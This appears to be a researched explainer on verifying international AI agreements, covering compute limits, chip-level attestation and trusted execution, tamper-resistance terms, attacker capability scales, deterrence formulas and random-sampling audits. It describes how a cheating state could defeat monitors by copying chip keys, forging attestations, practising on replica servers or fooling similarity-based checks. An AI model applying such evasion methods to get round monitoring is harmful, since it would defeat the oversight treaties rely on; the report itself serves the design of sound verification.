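# Adversary assumptions and tamper resistance in the verification of international AI agreements

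## What is AI treaty verification, and what does tampering threaten?

AI treaty verification means checking whether states are keeping their agreements to limit artificial intelligence. Most proposals concentrate on AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that chips take up space and have few other uses, whereas electricity has many uses, and data and algorithms fit on a few disks. Building a forbidden model takes a great many chips, and in a treaty between states, those chips are in buildings that the inspected state controls.

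Two rival states, A and B, might agree that nobody on their territory may train an AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations unless both governments approve. The figure is only an example, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report any training run above it. When B checks A's data centres, A is the prover, the party that must show it is following the rules, and B is the verifier. The roles swap when A checks B's data centres. A private company can also be a prover, and an international body can be a verifier.

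A limit of this kind is a compute threshold, where "compute" means computing power. The parties can set it as a total number of operations or as a processing speed, and they must also agree which chips count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, covers data-centre AI chips but not consumer graphics cards. If one chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 30,000 of them reach 10^26 operations in about 96 days. Baker and colleagues accordingly consider only "large-scale" activity, defined as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Their methods could not catch most smaller violations.

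The case resembles a real proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of AI training. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superhuman AI.

Governments are nowhere near signing such an agreement, but verification became a diplomatic subject in 2026. The Beijing summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in May led to plans for official talks on AI safety, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists verification among the concerns that could complicate those talks. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. In August the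 Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed an AI Verification Consortium of government, industry and philanthropy. IFP found that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of verification. In November *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with American and Chinese authors, examined how the two countries might develop verification methods that both trust.

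Trump and Xi have also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Military rules may be a poor place to start. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) rates detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons as hardly verifiable now and only somewhat more so after five years of serious effort. It rates rules on data-centre computation, the kind that A and B have signed, as not verifiable today but verifiable after the same five years.

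### The four tasks

The process starts with declarations. A tells B in confidence which large clusters (groups of AI chips working together) it has, and what it uses them for. Chips and uses that A reports are declared compute; whatever A leaves out is undeclared. Baker and colleagues, who adapted their scheme from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material, divide B's work into four tasks:

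- Check that A describes its declared work accurately (task 1.A). If A reports that a cluster spent a month training a weather model, B needs evidence that the chips did that and nothing else.
- Check that the declared work meets the rules (1.B). A could truthfully report a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and hope that B overlooks the missing approval.
- Check that declared clusters do no undeclared work (2.A). Over a year, the 30,000 chips above can perform nearly 3.8 × 10^26 operations. If A's reports explain only 70 per cent of that, the unexplained remainder is enough for a run over the limit.
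- Check that no undeclared clusters exist (2.B), whether in a corner of a known data centre or at a site B has never heard of.

If A passes all four checks, it cannot have broken the limit, because every large use of chips is then both known and permitted. The task labels have started to appear in other work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a design for recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, presents these records as raw evidence for tasks 1.A and 1.B.

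A cheat needs to defeat only one of the four tasks. Baker and colleagues infer that B's overall chance of catching a violation is roughly its chance on the weakest task, since a rational prover will cheat there. Excellent chip security does little for B if A can hide a warehouse of chips. They acknowledge that this rule of thumb overlooks a case in which A runs part of a forbidden job on declared chips and the rest on hidden ones, keeping each part too small to notice. They propose tightening the thresholds. If B can detect anything above half the limit in each of two places, a job split between them cannot exceed the full limit without being detected in at least one.

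B could do much of this work by reading everything on A's machines, but A will not allow it. A full declaration includes model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code, which are among the most valuable secrets an AI company or a military has, and B would like to steal them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) assumes that the verifier may try to steal secrets and that the prover may try to cheat. The evidence that leaves A's data centre therefore has to reveal little beyond whether A is complying, and many proposals have the chips produce it.

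### When the owner is the attacker

Computer security usually protects the owner of a machine from outsiders. A bank, for example, protects its servers from hackers, thieves and the occasional dishonest employee, but not from the bank itself. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security developed to protect users' privacy and confidentiality, whereas in compliance monitoring "the users themselves could be attackers". State A, the state being monitored, owns the building, hires the guards and can take a server apart.

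Some hardware already restrains its owner, and Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers collected several examples in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. iPhones block unauthorised applications, and some multiplayer games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to stop cheating. These examples show that such restraints can work, but they are weak evidence that the restraints would hold under a treaty, because a gamer lacks a state's budget and motive. The same report warns that commercial versions of these features are not usually designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

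Most proposals for on-chip verification, which relies on features built into the AI chips, combine three of these features. With secure boot, a chip checks the digital signature on its system software at startup and runs only software that an approved party has signed. Today that party is normally the manufacturer, though Baker and colleagues think a treaty could give the role to the verifier. Attestation is a message that identifies the chip and the software it is running. The chip signs the message with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor meant to keep data and code safe even from the machine's operator. The industry calls its use confidential computing. B could send an encrypted safety test to a TEE on A's server, where the test would run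 on A's encrypted model. Only a signed "pass" or "fail" would leave the TEE, which would keep the model hidden from B and the test hidden from A.

All of this depends on the chip being intact and the key staying secret. If A copies the key, any computer in A's possession can sign statements in the chip's name, and B's mathematics will accept them. The result is spoofing: false evidence that the verification system takes for real. It can reach each of the four tasks:

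- For the accuracy of declared work, a copied key lets A sign an invented record of a month's training.
- For compliance with the rules, a breached TEE lets A read B's test in advance and prepare a model to pass it, or forge the result outright.
- For undeclared work on declared clusters, A can alter the meter that counts operations, so that a busy chip reports itself idle.
- For undeclared clusters, A can move chips to a secret site while another device, holding their keys, goes on answering from the declared one.

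Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the private key as the main security problem for chips that report their own location. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their work repeats that current chips lack protection against a well-resourced attacker trying to extract the key. A forged location report is worse for the verifying country than a broken monitor, because it makes an inspection seem unnecessary, whereas a monitor that stops reporting gives the country a reason to send inspectors.

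Baker and colleagues also count it as tampering if A merely switches off a secure boot feature that the manufacturer made optional.

### Five words for one locked box

Discussions of these attacks use several similar terms, which writers outside the field often treat as synonyms. O'Gara and colleagues give five definitions. A server in A's data centre can illustrate how they differ. It has eight AI chips in a metal case, with a small security chip that counts their operations and signs the total.

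| Term | Meaning | On A's server |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-tamper | Any measure that makes physical interference harder | A lock, a layer of hard resin and an alarm inside the case all qualify |
| Tamper-evident | Does not stop interference, but leaves signs that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply | A seal runs across the lid. A can open the case tonight; B's inspector finds the broken seal at the next visit |
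| Tamper-resistant | Raises the cost beyond the means of some relevant attackers, but not all | The resin defeats the data centre's technicians. A's national laboratory gets through it |
| Tamper-proof | No relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat it | Neither the technicians nor the laboratory can reach the key or change the count |
| Tamper-respondent | Reacts when it detects interference | Sensors notice the drill and the security chip erases its key. The server can no longer sign reports |

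Whether a device is tamper-proof depends on who might attack it, so the label means little unless the maker names the attackers. The same enclosure can be tamper-proof against a cloud company but only tamper-resistant against a government. It can also lose the label over time as the tools for attacking it become cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues observe that this is happening with scanning electron microscopes, which image a chip's structure, and focused ion beams, which can alter it.

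Tamper-evidence depends on inspections. The seal does nothing for B if B's inspectors never come, or if A can replace it with a perfect copy before they do. Baker and colleagues nonetheless set tamper-evident secure boot, with random inspections for signs of tampering, as the minimum for on-chip verification, and regard full tamper-proofing as helpful but optional. This minimum is much easier to meet than an unbreakable chip, but it makes sense only if A cares about getting caught.

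One device can fit several of the definitions. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a second chip that monitors everything going in and out. They aim to make the enclosure tamper-proof, largely through a tamper response. A breach would wipe the signing key and could optionally blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

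### The main research agendas

Most of the ideas in this field come from a few long reports with overlapping authors. The CNAS report of January 2024 argued for governing AI through features on the chips. It also introduced the three grades of adversary that later writers use: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. It estimated that leading firms could build adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. In a MIRI report that November, Scher and Thiergart asked how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance. They concluded that physical access, such as inspectors in data centres, can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist.

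Three reports from April 2025, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describe the enclosure with a guarantee processor, or "flexHEG" for short. Petrie and colleagues wrote the overview. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers the possible uses between states.

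Two broader studies followed in July 2025. Baker and colleagues, mostly at the RAND research organisation, drew on 18 expert interviews and described six largely independent layers of verification: security features on chips, network taps (devices that copy the data passing along a cable), sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until research advances substantially. Harack and colleagues, a large group led from Oxford, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that states will use AI for their most secret work and that treaties may have to cover it too. They still judged that data-centre rules could be verified within a few years, given purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked.

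Petrie and colleagues disagree with Cankaya about how far to trust sealed hardware. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is technically feasible, and want it to resist tampering by states. In a June 2026 working paper for MIRI, Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, "if ever", be able to guarantee hardware against a highly capable adversary whose full abilities are unknown. Cankaya therefore designs a system in which A and B don't have to trust any of the same digital chips, and in which cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment for as long as it runs.

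## What do researchers assume a cheating state can do?

A threat model is a security engineer's description of the expected attacker. For an AI treaty, it has to cover how much state A, the prover, minds being caught cheating and how much it can do to cheat. Researchers have a separate scale for each.

### How much does the cheat mind exposure?

The CNAS report distinguishes three grades of adversary by their willingness to attack safeguards. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner of the chips has little motive to attack the safeguards. A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. An open adversary will attack a safeguard even if everyone finds out. The word "adversary" comes from computer security, and CNAS uses it for anyone trying to get around a mechanism, including a company that wants to evade a regulation.

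A cloud company that reports its computer use to its own government may belong in the first grade. State A normally belongs in the second, because it wants State B to keep obeying the treaty while A breaks it. A smuggler whose chips are already out of inspectors' reach belongs in the third, and loses nothing by drilling into the chips.

CNAS proposed introducing protections in stages. New firmware, the software built into a chip, could come first as an extra precaution on exports. Tamper-evident chips could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, and tamper-proof chips would reduce the need for those visits.

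A verification tool can be adequate for cooperative users and nearly useless against hostile ones. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Ansari rates it as ready for use with cooperative cloud providers, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their training as other work. The counters inside Nvidia's H100 chip already record how many operations the chip performs, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against a hostile owner.

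A's willingness can also change much faster than its abilities. If A decides that it will leave the treaty next month, it may immediately stop caring about broken seals.

### How much can the cheat do?

The usual scale of attackers' ability comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which examined how AI companies could protect their models from thieves. The scale has five "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5. Each level describes a single operation and gives an upper limit on its budget. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scale to the theft of research ideas.

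| Level | Staff | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal group; also a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | One year | $10 million | State-backed hackers, many intelligence agencies |
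| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

An OC5 team also has legal cover, the ability to intercept communications, and infrastructure its state has built over decades. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. For comparison, the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for all its cyber operations in 2020.

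However, a state might spend more than a billion dollars to violate a treaty. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example would cost $900 million at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100. A state that has spent that much on chips might spend another $900 million to use them in secret.

RAND's thief also starts from a worse position than A. RAND's list of 38 attack methods includes evading door controls, armed break-ins and a military takeover of the building. A needs none of these, because it already controls the building. RAND warned that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, and that companies will find security much harder where intelligence services use the power of the state on their own soil. B's monitoring equipment would always face that harder case, because it would be on A's soil. Calling A an "OC5 attacker" therefore understates the problem unless the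 threat model adds that A has physical possession of the equipment.

### Why B needs both scales

An adversary's willingness and ability to cheat call for different defences. Suppose a smuggling ring has OC3 resources and doesn't care who finds out. Inspections will not deter it, but a layer of hard resin and a chip that erases its keys may stop it. A's national laboratory can probably get through the resin, but A may forbid the attempt if inspectors are likely to notice.

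RAND's ratings partly mix capability with willingness. RAND asked 32 experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for attackers at each level. The ratings cover both whether the method would work and whether the attacker would accept the costs and risks of using it. A low rating for a state could therefore mean that the state can't use the method or that it would be unwilling to try. The experts also agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about lesser attackers, so the ratings are least certain for the attackers that matter most to a treaty.

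Ansari instead sorts attackers by identity, into commercial, non-state and nation-state actors. These categories are convenient for writing policy, but an engineer can't tell from the label "nation-state" whether the state fears discovery. For treaties, Ansari recommends tamper-evident hardware modeled on nuclear inspections, a recommendation that assumes the state fears discovery.

### What the main proposals assume

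The table compares three verification agendas with RAND's OC5 thief. The CNAS column follows the published summary of its report.

| Assumption | CNAS | Baker and colleagues | Cankaya | RAND's OC5 thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Attacker may hold the hardware | Prover houses and runs the chips | Prover houses the chips; cameras, sensors or guards watch the monitors | Must break in or recruit someone inside |
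| Budget and time | "Well-resourced"; no figure | "Extremely capable"; no figure | Highly capable state whose full abilities are unknown | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |
| Chip designers and factories | US and allied firms build the safeguards | May be working for the prover | Neither side has to trust the other's chips | Thief may infiltrate suppliers |
| Collusion between government and companies | Unstated | Assumed | Suppliers may serve their own governments | Not assumed: the company is the victim |
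| Insider help | Unstated | Staff may be accomplices or whistleblowers | Guards and inspectors may be corrupt | Bribery, extortion, planted job applicants |
| Fear of exposure | Depends on the grade | Assumed: cheats hide violations | Assumed | Assumed: theft is secret |

The missing budgets matter because OC4 and OC5 both describe well-resourced states, but OC5 has a hundred times as much money. O'Gara and colleagues want hardware to resist capable attackers, "potentially up to and including state-level actors", which an engineer could read as a firm requirement to stop states or as a distant aim. Without a budget figure, two teams can both report that their enclosure resists a state even if the enclosures are very different.

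The CNAS report does not address collusion, but this matters less for its original purpose, which was chiefly to help the United States control exported chips. American companies design most of the leading chips and allied countries make them, so the United States can rely on its own suppliers when it is the verifier. If China is the verifier and the United States the prover, China cannot rely on those suppliers in the same way, because they are based in the United States and its allies.

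Cankaya's design has a different gap. It deals with data centres that B already knows about and leaves hidden ones to other methods.

### When the suppliers help the cheat

Baker and colleagues make the harshest assumption about suppliers, which is that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all collude against the verifier as part of a government effort. A large share of the computer security specialists they interviewed said this differs from their usual threat models. Baker and colleagues think this difference helps explain why almost nobody in early 2025 was working on many of the specific problems they list.

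Ordinary security engineering nearly always relies on trusting someone. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), today's trusted execution environments depend on the manufacturer being honest and on whoever has physical access to the chip not attacking it. A state verifying a treaty can't rely on either assumption. Research on malicious hardware often considers a dishonest factory, but less often a dishonest designer.

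If B can't trust the designer, several routine arrangements become dangerous:

- A designer working for A could approve a firmware update that helps A cheat, so B would need a way to cancel the designer's authority.
- B can compare a finished chip with its blueprint, but the blueprint may itself contain a backdoor. Such a hidden malicious change is a hardware Trojan.
- B checks a chip's firmware against a known good copy. That copy usually comes from the designer.
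- The designer could understate the chip's speed. If the 30,000 chips were really 30 per cent faster than stated, A would gain about 1.1 × 10^26 unreported operations a year, enough for a run over the limit.

Baker and colleagues suggest remedies for each. For example, B could compare the speed of new chips with that of chips it already knows, or examine their circuits under a microscope. These checks are slow and expensive. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique gives enough protection across design and manufacture.

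The assumption matters more for some pairs of states than for others. If the United States inspects chips that China runs, the chips' designer is more likely to help the United States if it is Nvidia and China if it is Huawei. A treaty that covers both companies' chips has to allow for a designer that helps the inspected state.

### Practising on copies

State A can practice tampering with AI servers before it tampers with the ones state B is monitoring. It already owns thousands of the servers that B wants to monitor, so it can take some to a laboratory, fit them with the same seals and sensors, and attack them until it has a method that works reliably. It can ruin many servers in the process without B seeing any of the failures.

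Practice can make A much harder to catch. The 30,000 chips fill 3,750 servers of eight chips each. If opening a server leaves a visible mark one time in ten, A will mark about 375 servers, and B's inspectors should find one fairly soon. If practice cuts the rate to one in 10,000, A will probably leave no marks.

RAND's account of state hacking suggests that capable states already work this way. They develop attack methods in advance, maintain them and use them repeatedly, so each further attack costs far less than the first. Estimating A's costs from the price of a single break-in would therefore make A look weaker than it is. RAND also describes cases in which states used new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

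A's replica can't reproduce everything, though. It lacks the secret keys in B's real monitors, and A does not know which servers B's inspectors will choose. If several independent safeguards monitor the same server, A's method has to defeat all of them at once, every time it is used. A method that works in a laboratory may fail in a data centre with cameras running.

Baker and colleagues want the best available attackers, possibly including intelligence agencies, to try to break verification equipment before anyone relies on it. But each state has to prove its own compliance as well as verify the other's, so an agency that finds a flaw has a reason to keep it secret for its own country to use.

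### AI as a codebreaker

Any state worth inspecting under an AI treaty will have strong AI models, which it can use to search for weaknesses in the verification system. Digital signatures would be a valuable target because secure boot and attestation both depend on them.

Cryptographers measure the strength of a signature method in bits, and each lost bit halves the attacker's work. Forging a signature with 128-bit strength takes about 2^128 steps, far more than any computer could perform. If an AI model found a mathematical shortcut that cut the strength to 64 bits, forgery would take only about 1.8 × 10^19 steps, which a cheating state with large data centres could manage.

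If A could forge a signature by mathematics alone, it would never have to open the case, so every seal would stay intact and every inspection would find nothing. The flaw could also be hard to fix. Ansari describes a licensing design that builds one signature method into the chip's circuits and stores the public keys in memory that nobody can rewrite. If someone broke that method, the owners would have to replace the chips.

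AI also helps weaker attackers. In an earlier RAND study of hacking tasks, participants gained no statistically significant benefit from AI help. But *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI of April 2026 had made hacking methods available to far more people, including people without special expertise. RAND's levels describe attackers by their staff and money, and AI reduces how much of either an attack requires. A safeguard that RAND's experts would have expected to stop OC3 attackers in 2024 may not stop them now.

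Defenders have the same tools, and *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys the use of language models to plan security tests for new chips and to look for flaws before production. But defenders have their best opportunity before production starts, since engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the circuits of a finished chip. A can keep attacking that chip with each new generation of AI models for as long as the chip stays in service.

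### When the verifier is the spy

B may be as dishonest as A. Its monitoring devices would be near some of A's most valuable secrets, and Baker and colleagues warn that without strong precautions they could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. A network tap might copy model weights, and a device with a radio receiver might shut down the data centre on B's command. Chips that need regular permission from B to keep running would openly give B the power to shut them down. B could also use A's declarations as a list of military targets, though the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

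Baker and colleagues propose that both states use the same simple, published designs. A would watch the devices being made, scan each one before installing it, and take apart a random sample. It would cut the devices off from the internet, so that B could neither receive stolen data nor send a signal to many devices at once. Where B needs its own computers to analyse A's data, B would supply and guard the machines inside a room that A controls. A could block radio waves, search people as they leave, and limit how much information goes out.

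Limiting the flow of information protects large secrets far better than small ones. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes. A hidden channel carrying 1,000 bits a second would take about 250 years to leak one terabyte, but only 16 seconds to leak a page of notes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that research ideas can escape through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An inspector who couldn't smuggle out a model's weights might still learn how A trained it. A will therefore want to escort inspectors, as states do in nuclear arms control.

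A's defences against B also help A cheat. A needs published designs and sample devices to check for spying, but it can also use them to practise tampering. If stronger security around A's models shuts out B's intelligence services, B loses one way of discovering a violation.

### Should the attacker have limits?

There is some reason to assume the worst about a cheating state's abilities. RAND's government experts said that the public never hears about the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they know of, so estimates based on public cases will be too low. Mistakes are also expensive to fix. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, and the parties to a treaty can't wait for a new generation of chips each time someone finds a flaw.

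Assuming an attacker with no limits is a poor guide to design, because such an attacker defeats every safeguard by definition. Under that assumption, a paper seal is no better than the best enclosure anyone could build. Governments may even reject a system that would have stopped every attack the cheating state could carry out.

RAND avoids this by setting limits even at the highest level. It matches each level of attacker with a level of security, and its wording becomes more cautious as the attacker improves. A Security Level 4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations. For Level 5, RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most OC5 operations. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* gives an idea of what Level 5 requires, describing purpose-built facilities with one-way data links, fixed software and limited connections to the outside world. In that design,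 the defender also has the building's owner on its side, which is not true of B.

B can more usefully assume that A's laboratory will eventually open any chip it is given and that A's suppliers will help, and then estimate how many chips A has to open, how long that takes and how many chances inspectors get to notice. A training run over the limit uses 30,000 chips for 96 days. If A has to drill into each server by hand, it must do so 3,750 times, and any attempt might go wrong. But if one stolen key or firmware flaw unlocks every chip, A needs to succeed only once, so the number of chips no longer protects B.

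## Must verification prevent cheating, or is a high risk of detection enough?

Tamper-proof hardware would stop state A from cheating, whereas seals and inspections rely on A's fear of getting caught. The theory behind the second approach comes from cryptography and needs some adjustment to fit a treaty between states.

### The covert adversary

In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) studied computations between parties who distrust each other, such as bidders who want to find the winner of an auction without revealing their bids. Cryptographers had usually assumed either a semi-honest opponent, who follows the rules but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives, or a malicious one, who may do anything. Protocols designed for semi-honest opponents ran quickly but gave weak protection, while those designed for malicious ones were often too slow to use.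 Aumann and Lindell therefore defined a covert adversary, who is willing to break any rule but doesn't want to be caught. They thought this described adversaries in many commercial, political and diplomatic settings.

Their definition includes a deterrence factor, ε, which is the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat, whatever method the cheat chooses. Because a party might cheat in only one run out of 100, the guarantee is proportional to the strategy's chance of success. If a strategy has a 1 per cent chance of cheating successfully and ε is 1/2, the honest parties must catch it at least 0.5 per cent of the time.

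In one of their protocols, such a number comes from random checks. One party prepares several scrambled copies of the program that will do the computation. The other party picks all but one at random, opens them to check that they are correct, and uses the remaining copy. If one of ten copies is corrupt, the cheating goes undetected only if that copy is the one left unopened, which has a one in ten chance of happening. With a separate safeguard for the inputs, the deterrence factor is 1/2 for three copies and about 9/10 for ten.

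Aumann and Lindell also require that the protocol almost never accuse an honest party, and that all the honest parties agree on who cheated. Otherwise a cheat could blame a malfunction, or the others could fail to agree on a punishment. They allow the protocol to treat a party that stops halfway as a cheat, because a cheat could otherwise stop and claim that its computer had crashed.

Cankaya applies the model to states, including those with the best hackers in the world, and argues that a state's need for secrecy reverses the defender's usual disadvantage. Attackers who don't need secrecy can keep trying after they fail, but a covert attack is over as soon as the verifier notices one attempt. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a paper on checking AI outputs, adopts the same threat model for agreements between rival nations.

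The model is weaker when applied to data centres than in cryptography. Aumann and Lindell can prove a value of ε, given standard assumptions about what computers can't do. Nobody can prove one for a camera, a seal or a guard, so B has to estimate it from tests. A makes its own estimate, perhaps after practising on replicas, and uses that estimate, not B's, to decide whether to cheat.

### How likely must detection be?

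The deterrence factor doesn't show how much detection is enough, because that depends on what A stands to win and lose. Suppose A gains G if it cheats undetected and loses C if B catches it, both measured against obeying the treaty. If B detects cheating with probability d, cheating is worth on average

(1 − d) × G − d × C

to A. Obeying is better when this is negative, which happens when

d > G / (G + C).

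Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for arms-control inspections.

B needs a detection probability above 10 per cent if G is 10 and C is 90, but above 90 per cent if G is 90 and C is 10. The same inspectors and seals could therefore be enough for one violation but not for another.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives an example of a pause in AI development between two countries. Each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both observe, 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival doesn't answer, and 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and the race resumes. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, so a detection probability of about 32 per cent is enough to deter it. Gan chose these values rather than estimating them, so the 32 per cent figure can't be applied to a real treaty. The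 example does show that deterrence can work even when most cheating would go undetected.

### What if the cheat keeps its gain?

The formula assumes that a party caught cheating loses what it gained. Aumann and Lindell observe that a bank robber has less to fear from being caught if he can keep the money. Their strongest definition therefore requires that a party caught cheating learn nothing from the attempt.

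An AI treaty may be unable to meet that requirement. If B discovers a forbidden training run after A has finished it and copied the model, B can punish A but can't make A forget how to use the model. Daley (2026) says in *Proving the Negative* that detection at this stage provides information but doesn't serve as a warning.

If A keeps its whole gain even when caught, cheating is worth G − d × C, and deterrence requires d > G / C. With G at 10 and C at 90, the threshold rises only slightly, from 10 to about 11 per cent. With G at 90 and C at 10, d would have to exceed 900 per cent, which is impossible. A would cheat even if it were certain to be caught, because it would still gain 80 overall. Keeping a small part of the gain can have the same effect, since no detection probability would deter A if it could keep more than 10 of the 90.

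B can respond by detecting cheating earlier, so that A has gained less by then, or by making the punishment heavier. But A must also believe that B would carry out the punishment. In Gan's model, the punishment is that the other country resumes its own AI development. In the main example, that country gets a payoff of 1.0 by resuming and 0.6 by waiting, so the threat is believable. In a harsher scenario, a race has an 80 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, so the country that is ahead would rather keep waiting than join one, and its rival knows this. No amount of monitoring deters the rival until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

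### What can random checks find?

B can examine a random sample of what A's chips do, though not all of it. In Cankaya's design, monitors send B a cryptographic fingerprint of each record of the chips' work while A keeps the record itself. B later names some of the fingerprints, and A must produce the matching records for analysis inside a secure area.

Suppose a fraction p of the records are false. One random check misses the fraud with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

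1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one record in 1,000 is false and B makes 3,000 checks, B misses the fraud with probability 0.999^3,000, or about 5 per cent. It detects the fraud with a probability of about 95 per cent. The number of checks B needs for that level of confidence is roughly three divided by the false share:

| Share of records that are false | Checks needed for 95 per cent detection |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
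| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 per cent | 29,956 |

As long as the records far outnumber the checks, their total hardly affects the chance of detection. Three thousand checks do about as well on 100 million records as on one million, if the same share is false. This makes sampling attractive for large data centres. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for confirming that a claimed training run took place, re-runs randomly chosen segments of it. At the scale tested, the 29 checks in the table's first row would take one to four seconds of computing. Even fewer checks can be useful. In an example from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a customer who checks 10 of 1,000 blocks of work has about a 65 per cent chance of finding a fraud that affects 100 of them.

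These figures hold only if A can't predict the sample. A must hand over the fingerprints before it learns which records B will choose; otherwise it could falsify only the records that B won't check. Ticket inspection on Munich's public transport shows how predictability can undermine a good formula. Avenhaus calculates that a transport company should check passengers with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, so a fare of 3 and a fine of 60 would mean checking one passenger in 20. Munich's figures roughly fitted the formula. In the model, fines cover the cost of the inspectors, but in practice they covered only about half. One reason, Avenhaus suggests, is that habitual fare-dodgers recognise the inspectors and avoid them. A would have even more warning of a treaty inspector who had to apply to it for a visa.

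Each check must also recognise a false record. If a check recognises only half of the false records it examines, the 3,000 checks detect the fraud with a probability of about 78 per cent instead of 95. If A has found a kind of false record that always passes, more checks do not help. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) tested a system that re-runs a piece of AI work and measures how closely the new text resembles the submitted one. One false submission reversed the order of two American Civil War battles and changed their dates. The system scored it as very close to the correct version because both texts were about the same subject. Taking more samples did not improve detection of an attacker who knew the rule.

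Exact comparison would leave less room for such tricks. AI chips often give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so a cheat can blame a mismatch on this noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that a verifier can get identical results from modern systems for running AI models if it knows certain details of the hardware and software. B could then treat any difference as a failed check.

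Finally, the violation has to affect many items for a partial audit to be likely to detect it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that an audit of 10 per cent of a collection finds at least one of 50 bad items with a probability above 99 per cent. If only one item is bad, the probability is 10 per cent. This gives A a reason to cheat in as few places as possible.

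*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes inspecting a sample of chips, relying on the fact that large training runs need many chips or a long time. Suppose A owns a million chips and secretly uses 30,000 of them for 96 days to exceed the treaty limit. Each chip B picks has a 3 per cent chance of being one of the 30,000, so picking 99 chips gives B a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. To detect the run, B also needs that chip to hold a stored trace of it. If only half of the 30,000 do, B must inspect 199 chips for the same chance of success. A could use 3,000 chips for ten times as long, but B would then have ten times as many rounds of inspection to find one.

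Repeated checks are less valuable when they all measure the same thing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) divides a day's power readings into five-minute windows and looks for signs of training in each. A day has 288 windows, but B can't count them as 288 independent chances of detection, because the rhythm of the training and the background load stay the same throughout. Repetition still helped. In one set of results, the detector flagged 68 per cent of runs within an hour, 95 per cent within three hours and all of them within six.

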